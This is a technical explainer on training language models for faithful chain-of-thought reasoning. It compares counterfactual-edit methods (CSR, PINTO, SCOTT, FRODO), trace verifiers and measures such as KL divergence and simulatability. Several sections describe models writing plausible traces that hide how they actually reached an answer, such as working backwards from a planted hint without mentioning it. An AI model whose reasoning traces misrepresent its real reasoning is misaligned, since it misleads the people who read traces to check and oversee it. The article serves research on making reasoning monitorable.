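# Training language models for faithful reasoning with counterfactual edits and a trace verifier

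## What makes a reasoning trace faithful

For questions that take some working out, developers usually have a language model write its steps before its answer, a format called chain-of-thought. These steps make up a reasoning trace. People read traces to check answers, find mistakes and watch for misbehaviour, all of which assumes that the model used the steps to reach its answer. But sometimes a model writes a tidy trace and reaches its answer another way.

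One remedy is to reward the model during training for changing its answer when a step of its trace is broken. An editing program introduces an error into the step, and a second program confirms the error before the model can earn the reward. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) develops a version of this called counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR), mainly for arithmetic, logic and other domains with clear rules.

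In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers base a central claim on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

### Two routes to one answer

The model reads a question X, writes a trace T, then writes an answer Y. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model computes the answer from both the question and the trace. The procedure doesn't fix how much weight each one gets. Relevant information in the question can reach the answer through the trace, directly, or both ways at once. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws these as two separate paths and calls the direct one a shortcut.

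Writing the trace before the answer is therefore only weak evidence that the trace influenced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

### Correct, valid, plausible, faithful

Barez and colleagues use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Four different kinds of success are possible on this question, and they are easy to confuse.

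Whether a model gives a *correct answer* depends only on Y. The 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, and a model that simply recalls "30" has answered correctly regardless of what it wrote beforehand.

In a *valid trace*, every step follows from the question and the earlier steps. For example, "25 + 144 = 169, the root of 169 is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30" is a valid trace for finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides 5 and 12. In CSR's notation, a verifier assigns v(T) = 1 to a valid trace and v(T) = 0 to an invalid one. An invalid trace can still reach the correct answer. Barez and colleagues describe one that gives the third side as 16, then adds 13 instead without explaining the change and gets the right perimeter.

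A *plausible trace* convinces a human reader. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trigonometry prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a convincing multi-step derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the sum would equal 4.

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if the model's answer depends on it. Suppose a model writes that the square root of 169 is 16, adds 5 + 12 + 16, and answers 33. If correcting the 16 to 13 changes the answer to 30, the original trace was faithful, even though it was invalid and led to a wrong answer.

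The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than chain-of-thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that human judges can rate only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness by model, task or kind of input instead of treating it as a yes-or-no matter, since any explanation loses some information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

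Barez and colleagues require more than dependence: they want each step to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the steps, the trace to include every critical cause, and the reasoning to be sound. They relax the soundness requirement because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Training on broken traces is relevant to the first two requirements.

### Why scoring the answer leaves shortcuts open

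Fine-tuning trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text on a narrower set of examples. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. With supervision by final answer, the loss depends only on Y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105.

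It is 0.105 whether the 0.9 came through the trace or around it. In ordinary training data the trace is mostly sound and agrees with the question, so both routes end at the same answer and no example ever penalises the shortcut. Akter and colleagues blame this kind of training for unfaithful reasoning. The diagnosis fits the logic of the loss, though the logic shows only that shortcuts are permitted, and how often models take them is an empirical matter. (In reinforcement learning with answer-only rewards, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, saw the trace's influence on the answer fall on 19 of 40 tasks.)

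Step-by-step supervision scores the trace as well as the final answer. A person or a trained model marks each step, and the model being trained learns to write steps that pass. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measures final-answer error separately from trace error, which counts faulty reasoning even when the answer is right. Training on answer labels achieved a low final-answer error with less labeling, but a low trace error required step-by-step feedback or something that approximated it.

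That improves validity, but it doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the trace, because a model can learn to write valid steps and still answer directly from the question. Scores for the answer and the steps describe only the text the model wrote, so they don't measure what the answer would have been with a different trace.

### Changing the trace and watching the answer

One can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by changing the trace, keeping the question fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. Akter and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, in which the correct answer is 12, from 20 − 8. When the trace is edited to say 20 + 8, a conventionally trained model still answers 12, while their CSR-trained model answers 28.

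In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran such interventions on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. In another, a second language model rewrote one sentence to add a mistake, and the original model continued from there. For example, in one trace about television ownership, the model had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

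The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were inserted into the trace. How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with whether the trace improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, writing a trace lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on four tasks where it raised accuracy.

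These tests have two limits that matter for training. Lanham and colleagues estimated from reading samples that "at least 80%" of the edits introduced plausible mistakes, so some of the unchanged answers may have followed edits that introduced no mistake. They also could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning. Each test could rule out one way of being unfaithful, but none could certify a trace as faithful.

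Their best-known finding has held up less well. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, which suggested that larger models reason less faithfully. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three open model families and found a similar trend in some of them. But weak models often favour a particular answer letter whatever the question, so they may give the same answer with and without a trace for that reason alone. Once Bentham and colleagues corrected for this, the measure tracked accuracy closely (an R² of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). A model that can already solve a problem without a trace will give the same answer with one, so the comparison shows little more than whether the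 model needed the trace.

The most careful recent measurement is in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so its answers depended more on the trace when the task was harder for it.

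As Jia and Mu point out, the raw comparison mixes difficulty with type of edit, because the GSM8K edits changed numbers or arithmetic signs while the others changed wording. They therefore tested wording edits on GSM8K, which misled the model 6.5% of the time, and numerical edits on hard multi-step arithmetic, which misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty remained the main factor, at least in models of seven to nine billion parameters, the only sizes they tested.

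A correct answer after a broken step is hard to interpret. The model may have bypassed the trace, or it may have caught the error and fixed it, which Jia and Mu call self-correction. When they had a language model sort the cases, the share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of its instructions.

Evidence on the largest models is more limited. In the preprint *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 commercial and open models. On GSM8K, this changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the test can miss dependence on the trace as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the maths problems right with a trace and 2% without one, but removing one sentence almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as evidence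 that the particular steps are interchangeable, but it could equally mean that the trace contains repeated information.

### Measuring how far the answer moves

Counting changed answers loses information, because breaking a trace may shift the model's answer probabilities a good deal without changing the most likely answer. These probabilities, given a question X and a trace T, are the model's *answer distribution*, written P(Y | T, X).

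Suppose the question has two possible answers, yes and no. With the original trace, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a broken trace, T', it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still yes, but the model is much less confident in it.

The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer, divide its original probability by its new one and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the original probability:

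KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p is the distribution with the original trace and q the one with the broken trace.

| Original (yes, no) | After the edit (yes, no) | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.23 | unchanged |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 | changed |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.001, 0.999 | 5.89 | changed |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | changed |

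The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It has no upper limit, and it keeps growing as the new probability of "yes" approaches zero, long after the answer has flipped. It also depends on direction. Going from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.37, and the reverse gives 0.51. Divergence should not be treated as equivalent to a changed answer, because a nearly undecided model can flip when its probabilities barely move, as in the last row of the table.

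In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's direct access to the question and measured the KL shift. The size of the shift depended heavily on how confident the model was initially. This is a further complication, because well-trained models are often very confident.

### Dependence and disclosure

Much of the published evidence that traces are unfaithful comes from tests of *disclosure*, which is whether the trace names everything that influenced the answer. These tests don't measure *dependence*, which is whether the answer uses the trace. In a typical experiment, the researcher adds a hint to the question ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C"), the model switches to C, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the professor.

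An answer can depend on a trace that omits something that influenced the model. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to write down only the considerations that favour C, and then to answer C because of them, without mentioning the remark. A model might also mention the remark in its trace but then answer directly from the question, without relying on the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, showed that a model can use a trace that never mentions the hint. In their small open models, at least 80% of the hint-driven switches came with traces that failed the disclosure test because they didn't mention the hint. When they replaced each of these traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had been using many of these traces. They also found that part of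 the hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace.

Confusing disclosure with dependence can undermine the validation of a measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on hinted questions. The first acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the second in 54.3%, so they expected that removing the trace would shift the answer distribution more in the first model. It shifted less, and they concluded that this KL measure is unreliable. They may be right, since a second measure of dependence, which estimates the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the trace, ranked the models as they expected. But they judged the KL measure by disclosure, and a sound measure of dependence need not rank models the same way.

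Akter and colleagues designed CSR to make the answer depend on the trace as a necessary step. The loss has no term for what the trace leaves out, so a model could satisfy it completely without ever mentioning the professor.

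## Choosing how the answer should respond to a broken trace

Anyone who trains a model on broken traces has to decide what the model should answer when it reads one. Take the GSM8K problem on which CSR moved the answer from 12 to 28. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. How much does she have left? In the valid trace she spends 4 × 2 = 8 dollars and keeps 20 − 8 = 12. Akter and colleagues change one sign, so that the last step reads "20 + 8 = 12". They leave the 12 where it was. (In January 2026 Akter and colleagues revised the preprint and retitled it *Causal Consistency Regularization*; the example is from an earlier version.)

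### Three ways to answer 12

Akter and colleagues take the conventional model's answer of 12 as a sign that it ignores the last step. The model could also have copied the 12 that remains at the end of the edited step, or it could have read "20 + 8", worked out that buying crayons doesn't add to Jessie's money, and corrected the sign. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of correction in *Making Reasoning Matter*, where GPT-4 treated altered maths steps as mistakes and carried on to the correct answer.

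Only a model that ignores the trace has the fault the training is supposed to remove. A model that copies the 12 depends entirely on the trace, but not on the part that changed. A model that repairs the error does what most users would want, because Jessie does have 12 dollars left.

An answer of 28 isn't clearly right either, because the model has to follow the plus sign and ignore the "= 12" right after it. The edited step contradicts itself, so 12 and 28 each agree with part of it. A model might also be uncertain and give, say, a probability of 0.5 to 12 and 0.4 to 28, which seems a reasonable response to the contradiction.

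Other edits to the same step would separate some of these processes. The table gives the answer that each process would produce.

| Last step after the edit | Copies the written result | Recomputes the written sum | Ignores the trace | Repairs the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 8 = 12 | 12 | 28 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 + 8 = 28 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 − 8 = 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 + 8 = (text ends) | nothing to copy | 28 | 12 | 12 |

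Truncating the trace before it states the old result prevents the model from copying that result. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that corrupts a step and deletes every later one, which removes any restatement of the old result. In the crayon trace, the edited step itself contains the old result, so the cut would have to come right after the equals sign.

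The last two columns are identical in every row, so we can't tell the shortcut from the repair by the answer alone, however we edit this step. A training program that scores only the answer will give both the same score.

### Training for less confidence

The mildest target is a drop in confidence. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model to be less confident in its answer when the trace was damaged or hidden.

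PINTO splits the work between two models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, writes a short trace arguing for each option of a multiple-choice question. Its prompt contains seven worked examples, and its weights stay fixed. A second model, T5-base, with 220 million parameters, then reads the question with each trace in turn and scores the corresponding option. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the answer distribution. Wang and colleagues wanted a trace for every option because a single trace usually reveals its conclusion, which would leave the second model with nothing to decide.

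They damage the traces in one of two ways, chosen at random for each training batch. Masking stops the small model from attending to the trace. Replacement swaps 30% of the trace's tokens for random ones from the whole vocabulary. They don't check what the damaged trace means in either case.

The trained response comes from label smoothing, a standard technique that moves some of the target probability from the correct answer to the others:

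Q′(a) = (1 − ε) · Q(a) + ε · U(a)

Q gives 1 to the correct option and 0 to the rest, U spreads its probability evenly over all the options, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to smooth. With five options and ε = 0.2, the target is 0.84 for the correct option and 0.04 for each of the others. The loss on a damaged trace R′ is then

L = −Σ Q′(a) · log P(a | question, options, R′)

and the training program adds it to the ordinary loss on the intact trace.

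The correct option has the highest probability in Q′ for any ε below 1. A model that matched this target perfectly would therefore never change its answer when the trace broke, and a count of changed answers would be zero. The KL divergence from a fully confident answer to the smoothed one would be small but nonzero, at 0.17 in the five-option example.

### Simulatability, and what it misses

Wang and colleagues measured neither changed answers nor KL. They used leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, which comes from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the first model's answers, right or wrong. LAS is the improvement in its predictions when it can read the trace:

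LAS = accuracy from question and trace − accuracy from question alone

If the simulator predicts 60% of the answers from the question alone and 84% with the trace added, LAS is 24 points. A trace that states the answer makes the prediction trivial, so Hase and colleagues also control for this leakage.

These are the results for PINTO on four sets of commonsense and science questions, with accuracy in per cent and LAS in points. "Standard" is the same pair of models trained without the loss on damaged traces. "Answer first" is a separate T5-base model that answers and then writes a justification.

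| Question set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, standard | LAS, PINTO | LAS, masking only | LAS, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 59.48 | 61.67 | 18.75 | 24.22 | 17.44 | 6.86 |
| StrategyQA | 57.11 | 60.87 | 1.50 | 3.35 | 1.74 | −2.68 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.65 | 58.85 | 17.03 | 18.02 | 13.06 | 12.30 |
| QASC | 37.50 | 37.82 | 37.91 | 38.98 | 34.06 | 18.48 |

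PINTO improved both measures on all four sets, though by very little on QASC. Wang and colleagues also trained it on one set and tested it on another, and it did better than the standard version in all five pairings they tried. The gain in LAS came more from replacement than from masking. With masking alone, LAS was lower than the standard version's on three of the four sets, so training the model to give uncertain answers when it has no trace did not, by itself, tie its answers more closely to the traces it had.

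The model in the last column answers before it writes a trace, so its answer can't depend on the trace, yet it scored 12.30 LAS on OpenBookQA and 18.48 on QASC. A justification written after the answer can still predict it very well. LAS therefore measures how well the trace and answer match, which is some evidence that the answer depends on the trace but isn't enough to establish that it does.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to an intervention. They had GPT-NeoX write traces for a randomly chosen different question, kept the original options, and gave these irrelevant traces to the small model. PINTO lost 2.62 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, against 0.88 for the standard version, and 1.55 against 0.35 on OpenBookQA. PINTO's larger losses are in the right direction but tiny. On CommonsenseQA, a model that relied on the traces alone should have fallen far towards chance, which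 is 20% with five options. PINTO stayed near 59%, about the score of a T5 model that never saw a trace, so most of its answers evidently came from the question.

### Training for a particular wrong answer

A stricter target specifies the new answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, trained a model to give a wrong answer whenever the trace argued for it. (Peifeng Wang is the first author of both papers.)

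SCOTT is a form of distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a large teacher. The teacher is again GPT-NeoX and the student is T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters. For ordinary training, the teacher receives a question with its correct answer and writes a trace in support. For counterfactual training, it receives the same question with a wrong answer, as though that were correct, and writes a trace r′ in support of that. The student then reads the question and r′, and the loss covers only the tokens of the wrong answer a′:

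L = −Σ log P(a′ token | question, r′, earlier answer tokens)

Each question now appears in training with two traces and two answers, so a student that goes straight from question to answer must get one of them wrong. On the crayon problem, the equivalent would be the answer 28 paired with a trace that leads consistently to 28, without the contradiction in "20 + 8 = 12".

All this depends on traces that support their answers, and early models often failed to write them. Of 100 traces that Wang and colleagues sampled from GPT-3, 37% did not justify the answer. They therefore changed how the teacher picks tokens, favouring those that are more likely given the intended answer than given a different answer (or none). If a token has probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, its score rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. In a human evaluation on StrategyQA, this raised the share of traces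 that supported the correct answer from 48% to 63%. Writing a trace that supports a wrong answer is presumably harder.

In Wang and colleagues' bar charts, the counterfactual loss raised the students' LAS, while accuracy stayed about level with the other distilled students. Their LAS is the plain difference given above, with no separate control for leakage. They also randomly replaced half the tokens in the student's own traces, which is a more useful test of whether the answer depends on the trace. A student trained on human-written traces lost as little as 1.1% of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it was barely using its own traces. The counterfactual loss made students more sensitive to the replacement. Larger students answered more questions correctly but had lower LAS.

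SCOTT's accuracy looks worse in a later comparison by Paul and colleagues. They report that SCOTT scored 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, while a T5-3B pipeline with ordinary fine-tuning on traces scored 65.1% and 72.0%. The counterfactual loss may not be the cause, because the pipeline learned from GPT-3's traces and SCOTT's teacher was a much weaker model.

SCOTT has a more specific problem in how it separates the two kinds of training. To avoid confusing the student, Wang and colleagues put the tag [Factual] or [Counterfactual] at the start of both input and output. On yes/no questions, they also produce the wrong answer by flipping the right one. A student could then achieve a low loss without reading the trace, by working out the answer from the question and giving the opposite if the tag is [Counterfactual]. This shortcut fails with five or eight options, because the tag doesn't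 reveal which wrong answer the trace supports. Even then, a student could follow the trace under [Counterfactual] and answer from the question alone under [Factual]. The tag makes these shortcuts available, but the test with random tokens suggests that the students did not rely on them entirely, since their sensitivity rose on CommonsenseQA and also on CREAK, a true/false dataset.

### Adding a penalty for the old answer

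FRODO, Paul and colleagues' system, has one model that writes traces and another that answers from them. It uses counterfactual traces in both models, but for different purposes.

Broken traces serve as negative examples for the model that writes traces. GPT-3 supplies a correct trace and a counterfactual or irrelevant one for each question, and direct preference optimisation trains the writer to prefer the correct one. The loss is −log σ(f(correct) − f(counterfactual)), where f is how much more likely a trace has become since preference training began and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two increases are equal and 0.13 when the correct trace's increase is larger by 2. This training improves the traces the writer produces but has no direct effect on how an answer responds to a trace.

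For the model that answers, the counterfactual trace is something to follow. Its loss combines three terms:

- −log P(correct answer | question, correct trace)
- −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual trace)
- max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the correct answer's raw score with the correct trace minus its score with the counterfactual trace

The second term is SCOTT's idea without the tag, so the model has only the trace to tell it which answer to give. The third pushes the score of the old answer down when the trace changes, and stops pushing once the gap reaches 1. (Paul and colleagues print this term with a plus sign before the gap, which would reward the reverse. Their description makes it fairly clear that the sign is a slip.)

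They compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same kind of traces but not the extra losses. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent of ordinary fine-tuning, then of FRODO.

| Model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770 million) | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
| T5-3B | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
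| Llama-2-7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

Accuracy rose in every case, partly because the traces improved. On T5-large, average accuracy fell by 1.9 points without the preference training, 3.1 without the wrong-answer term and 2.8 without the gap term.

Paul and colleagues measured dependence with what they call the controlled indirect effect. It is the model's accuracy on a question when given a trace for that question, minus its accuracy when given a trace for an altered version. GPT-4 writes both traces. For example, one question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its trace concludes that the two gods are much alike. A model that answers yes to the Vulcan question when given the Neptune trace has followed the trace.

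On StrategyQA this effect was 32.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9 with FRODO. On QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, it rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Most of the improvement came from the wrong-answer term, and without it the figures were 34.6 and 28.7. The improvement is modest for a model trained on almost exactly this task. If the model had always followed the trace, the effect on yes/no questions would have been nearly as large as its accuracy, so many answers must have stayed the same when the model was given Neptune-style traces. It also isn't obvious that the model should follow these traces, since they are sound but answer a different question, which a careful reader would notice.

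PINTO, SCOTT and FRODO are now dated. None of them trained a model larger than 7 billion parameters, and most of the questions had only a few options. Simulators are still in use. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training models of up to 235 billion parameters with a reward for traces from which a simulator can predict the model's answers to altered questions. Simulators became 35 points more accurate when the alteration was a planted cue, but only 2 points more accurate on general alterations. That reward changes the trace to fit the model's behaviour, whereas the targets compared here change the answer to fit the trace.

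### Training for any change

Akter and colleagues expect a faithful model that reads a broken trace to change its answer "or at least become less certain", and CSR accepts either. Its loss subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after the edit, so any movement earns a reward. No one has to supply the new answer. (*LIFT (2025)* uses a related quantity, the fall in the original answer's log-probability when a counterfactual statement replaces a step.)

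In practice the reward strongly favors one of the two responses. Suppose the only possible answers to the crayon question are 12, 28 and 7, and that with the valid trace the model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Response to the broken trace | 12 | 28 | 7 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the sum | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.77 |
| Gives an arbitrary number | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.77 |
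| Becomes completely uncertain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Repairs the error | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The KL term rewards a confident 7 exactly as much as a confident 28, because the divergence depends almost entirely on how little probability remains on 12. A completely uncertain answer gets about a quarter of that reward. In the published example, the trained model answers 28, which is encouraging, but any preference for 28 over 7 must come from the model's existing arithmetic ability and from the ordinary loss on intact traces.

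Akter and colleagues tried to train for uncertainty directly by pulling the answer distribution on a broken trace towards an even spread over all possible answers. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, this made the model sensitive to the trace but reduced accuracy more than the KL reward did. PINTO's version of the same idea came with higher accuracy. One likely reason is that PINTO only partly smooths the distribution, so the correct option remains the most probable. An even spread also makes more sense over five options than over every possible answer to an arithmetic problem, where a wrong sign in the last step is no reason to think 12 as unlikely as 7,000.

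### Weighing the targets

| Method | How the trace breaks | Response in training | On the crayon problem | Needs a wrong answer in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINTO | Hidden, or 30% random tokens | Correct answer, less confidence | 12, with lower probability | No |
| SCOTT | Teacher argues for a wrong answer | That answer, under a tag | 28 | Yes |
| FRODO | Language model argues for a wrong answer | That answer, and a lower score for the old one | 28 | Yes |
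| CSR | Small edit that a verifier confirms | Any shift in the answer distribution | Anything but a confident 12 | No |

A named alternative is the clearest training signal, because it rewards a model for following the trace to its conclusion, not just for changing its answer. It is also the hardest to supply. With multiple-choice questions, the designer can pick a wrong option and ask for an argument for it. With an edited calculation, a program has to carry the change through the later steps. If the editor turns 4 × 2 = 8 into 4 + 2 = 6, the later steps have to become 20 − 6 = 14. Some edits have no alternative answer. If an edit removes a premise from a logical proof, the conclusion may no longer follow, and the only sensible response is then uncertainty. PINTO's target suits that case well, but SCOTT and FRODO can't express uncertainty, and CSR gives a higher reward for confidently rejecting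 the original answer.

Vague or failed edits do the least harm in PINTO. If a trace is still readable with 30% random tokens, the model learns to be slightly too cautious about noise but still ranks the correct answer highest. These edits do more harm in SCOTT and FRODO, which train the student to give the wrong answer paired with a trace even when the trace doesn't support it. The student then has to get that answer from somewhere other than the trace.

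The opposite danger is that the model learns to obey errors. SCOTT and FRODO train the model to give false answers when the trace is broken, and CSR withholds its reward from a model that catches the mistake and still answers 12. PINTO only discourages confidence in the answer. SCOTT's tag offers some protection because it marks the cases in which the student should follow a bad argument, but it also weakens the training. The evaluations have the same tension, since a larger loss of accuracy counts as an improvement in both PINTO's test with irrelevant traces and FRODO's measure of indirect effect.

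In exchange, the designer gets a model that people can correct. When Wang and colleagues gave SCOTT's students better traces, the students with counterfactual training improved more than the others, and PINTO gained more from human-written traces than the models it was compared with. A model that ignores a bad trace by taking a shortcut will also ignore a good one. A model that repairs errors could answer correctly despite a bad trace and still benefit from a good one, but none of these targets rewards repair.

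CSR's target is easy to apply but makes the edit harder to get right, because rewarding any movement away from the original answer is safe only if the edited trace no longer supports that answer. If the editor rewrites 4 × 2 as 2 × 4, the trace still supports 12, but the KL term would reward the model for moving away from 12. PINTO could use random words because its target was so mild.

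## Building the editor and the trace verifier

CSR uses two programs to decide which edits earn its reward. An *editor* proposes a change to the trace, and a *trace verifier* checks the trace before and after the change.

### The gate

For each training question, the model writes a trace T and the editor turns it into T′. The training program adds the KL reward only if v(T) = 1 and v(T′) = 0, meaning that the original trace is valid and the edited one is not. The table applies this rule, called the gate, to the last step of the crayon problem.

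| Original trace | Edited trace | Last step, before → after | KL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Invalid | 20 − 8 = 12 → 20 + 8 = 12 | Yes |
| Valid | Valid | 20 − 8 = 12 → 12 = 20 − 8 | No |
| Invalid | Invalid | 20 − 8 = 15 → 20 + 8 = 15 | No |
| Invalid | Valid | 20 + 8 = 12 → 20 − 8 = 12 | No |

When the original and edited traces are both valid, the edit has usually changed only the form of a step, and rewarding a change in the answer would train the model to react to rewording. When both are invalid, the model had no sound argument to depend on, so its response to a second error is largely uninformative. An edit can also accidentally repair an invalid trace. A model that follows its trace might then change a wrong answer to the right one, which is desirable, but the KL reward would be just as high for a change from right to wrong.

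When an example fails the gate, the program still trains the model on it with the ordinary loss. But the gate affects which questions train the model to depend on its trace. A model writes more valid traces on questions it finds easy, and Jia and Mu found that answers depend least on the trace when the task is easy. CSR therefore applies mostly to questions where shortcuts are likely, and very little to questions the model can't yet reason through.

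Akter and colleagues report that the original trace was already incoherent in 8–12% of training examples, which made the training signal noisy. A working gate should have excluded those examples, so either the verifier accepted many incoherent traces or they were describing a simpler version of the method that had no gate.

### What each verifier checks

For GSM8K, a set of arithmetic rules checks the equations in the trace and rejects it if one is false.

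ProofWriter is a set of logic questions whose answers follow from stated facts and rules. Its verifier is a forward-chaining engine, which starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Given "Anne is kind" and "kind people are nice", it adds "Anne is nice". The editor can invert a rule, drop a premise or change a quantifier such as "all", and the engine then checks whether the conclusion still follows. If the trace contains a second route to the same conclusion, the engine finds it and the gate correctly rejects the edit.

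For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the trace is a plan in plain English followed by code, and the verifier runs the unit tests that come with the task. An edit counts only if it makes at least one test fail. The tests check the code against the task's requirements, so they can catch a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. They miss bugs that appear only on inputs they don't cover. If the editor changes < to <= and no test tries the boundary value, the gate rejects the edit even though it introduced a bug. The tests also run only the code, so an edit to the English plan alone can't make them fail, and CSR never trains the model to follow the plan.

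HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one document, and the trace is a sequence of supporting sentences. Here the verifier is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The editor can swap the entity that links two documents, negate a relation, or insert a plausible but irrelevant sentence. If the question asks where a film's director was born, replacing the director's name in one sentence breaks the link between the film and the birthplace. When the editor only inserts an irrelevant sentence, the original sentences still imply the answer, so if that edit passes the gate, the entailment model has probably made a mistake.

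### Sound arithmetic for the wrong question

Suppose the editor changes the last crayon step to "20 + 8 = 28" and carries the change through, so that the trace ends with Jessie having 28 dollars left. Every equation is true. The verifier in Akter and colleagues' algorithm receives only the trace, so an arithmetic checker cannot detect that buying crayons should leave Jessie with less money. It returns v(T′) = 1, and the gate discards the edit.

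That's unfortunate, because SCOTT and FRODO need a large language model to write this kind of trace. The arithmetic checker looks for false equations, but the KL reward requires a trace that no longer supports the original answer, and a trace can have either property without the other.

| Edit to a valid trace | False equation? | Still supports 12? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 − 8 = 12 becomes 20 + 8 = 12 | Yes | Unclear | Accepts |
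| 20 − 8 = 12 becomes 20 + 8 = 28 | No | No | Rejects |
| 4 × 2 = 8 becomes 2 × 4 = 8 | No | Yes | Rejects |
| A closing check, 12 + 8 = 20, becomes 12 − 8 = 20 | Yes | Yes | Accepts |

The edit to the closing check is the worrying case. It leaves the calculation that produced 12 intact, so a sensible reader would still answer 12, yet the gate accepts the edit and the loss rewards the model for changing its answer. A more accurate arithmetic checker wouldn't help, because the edited equation is false.

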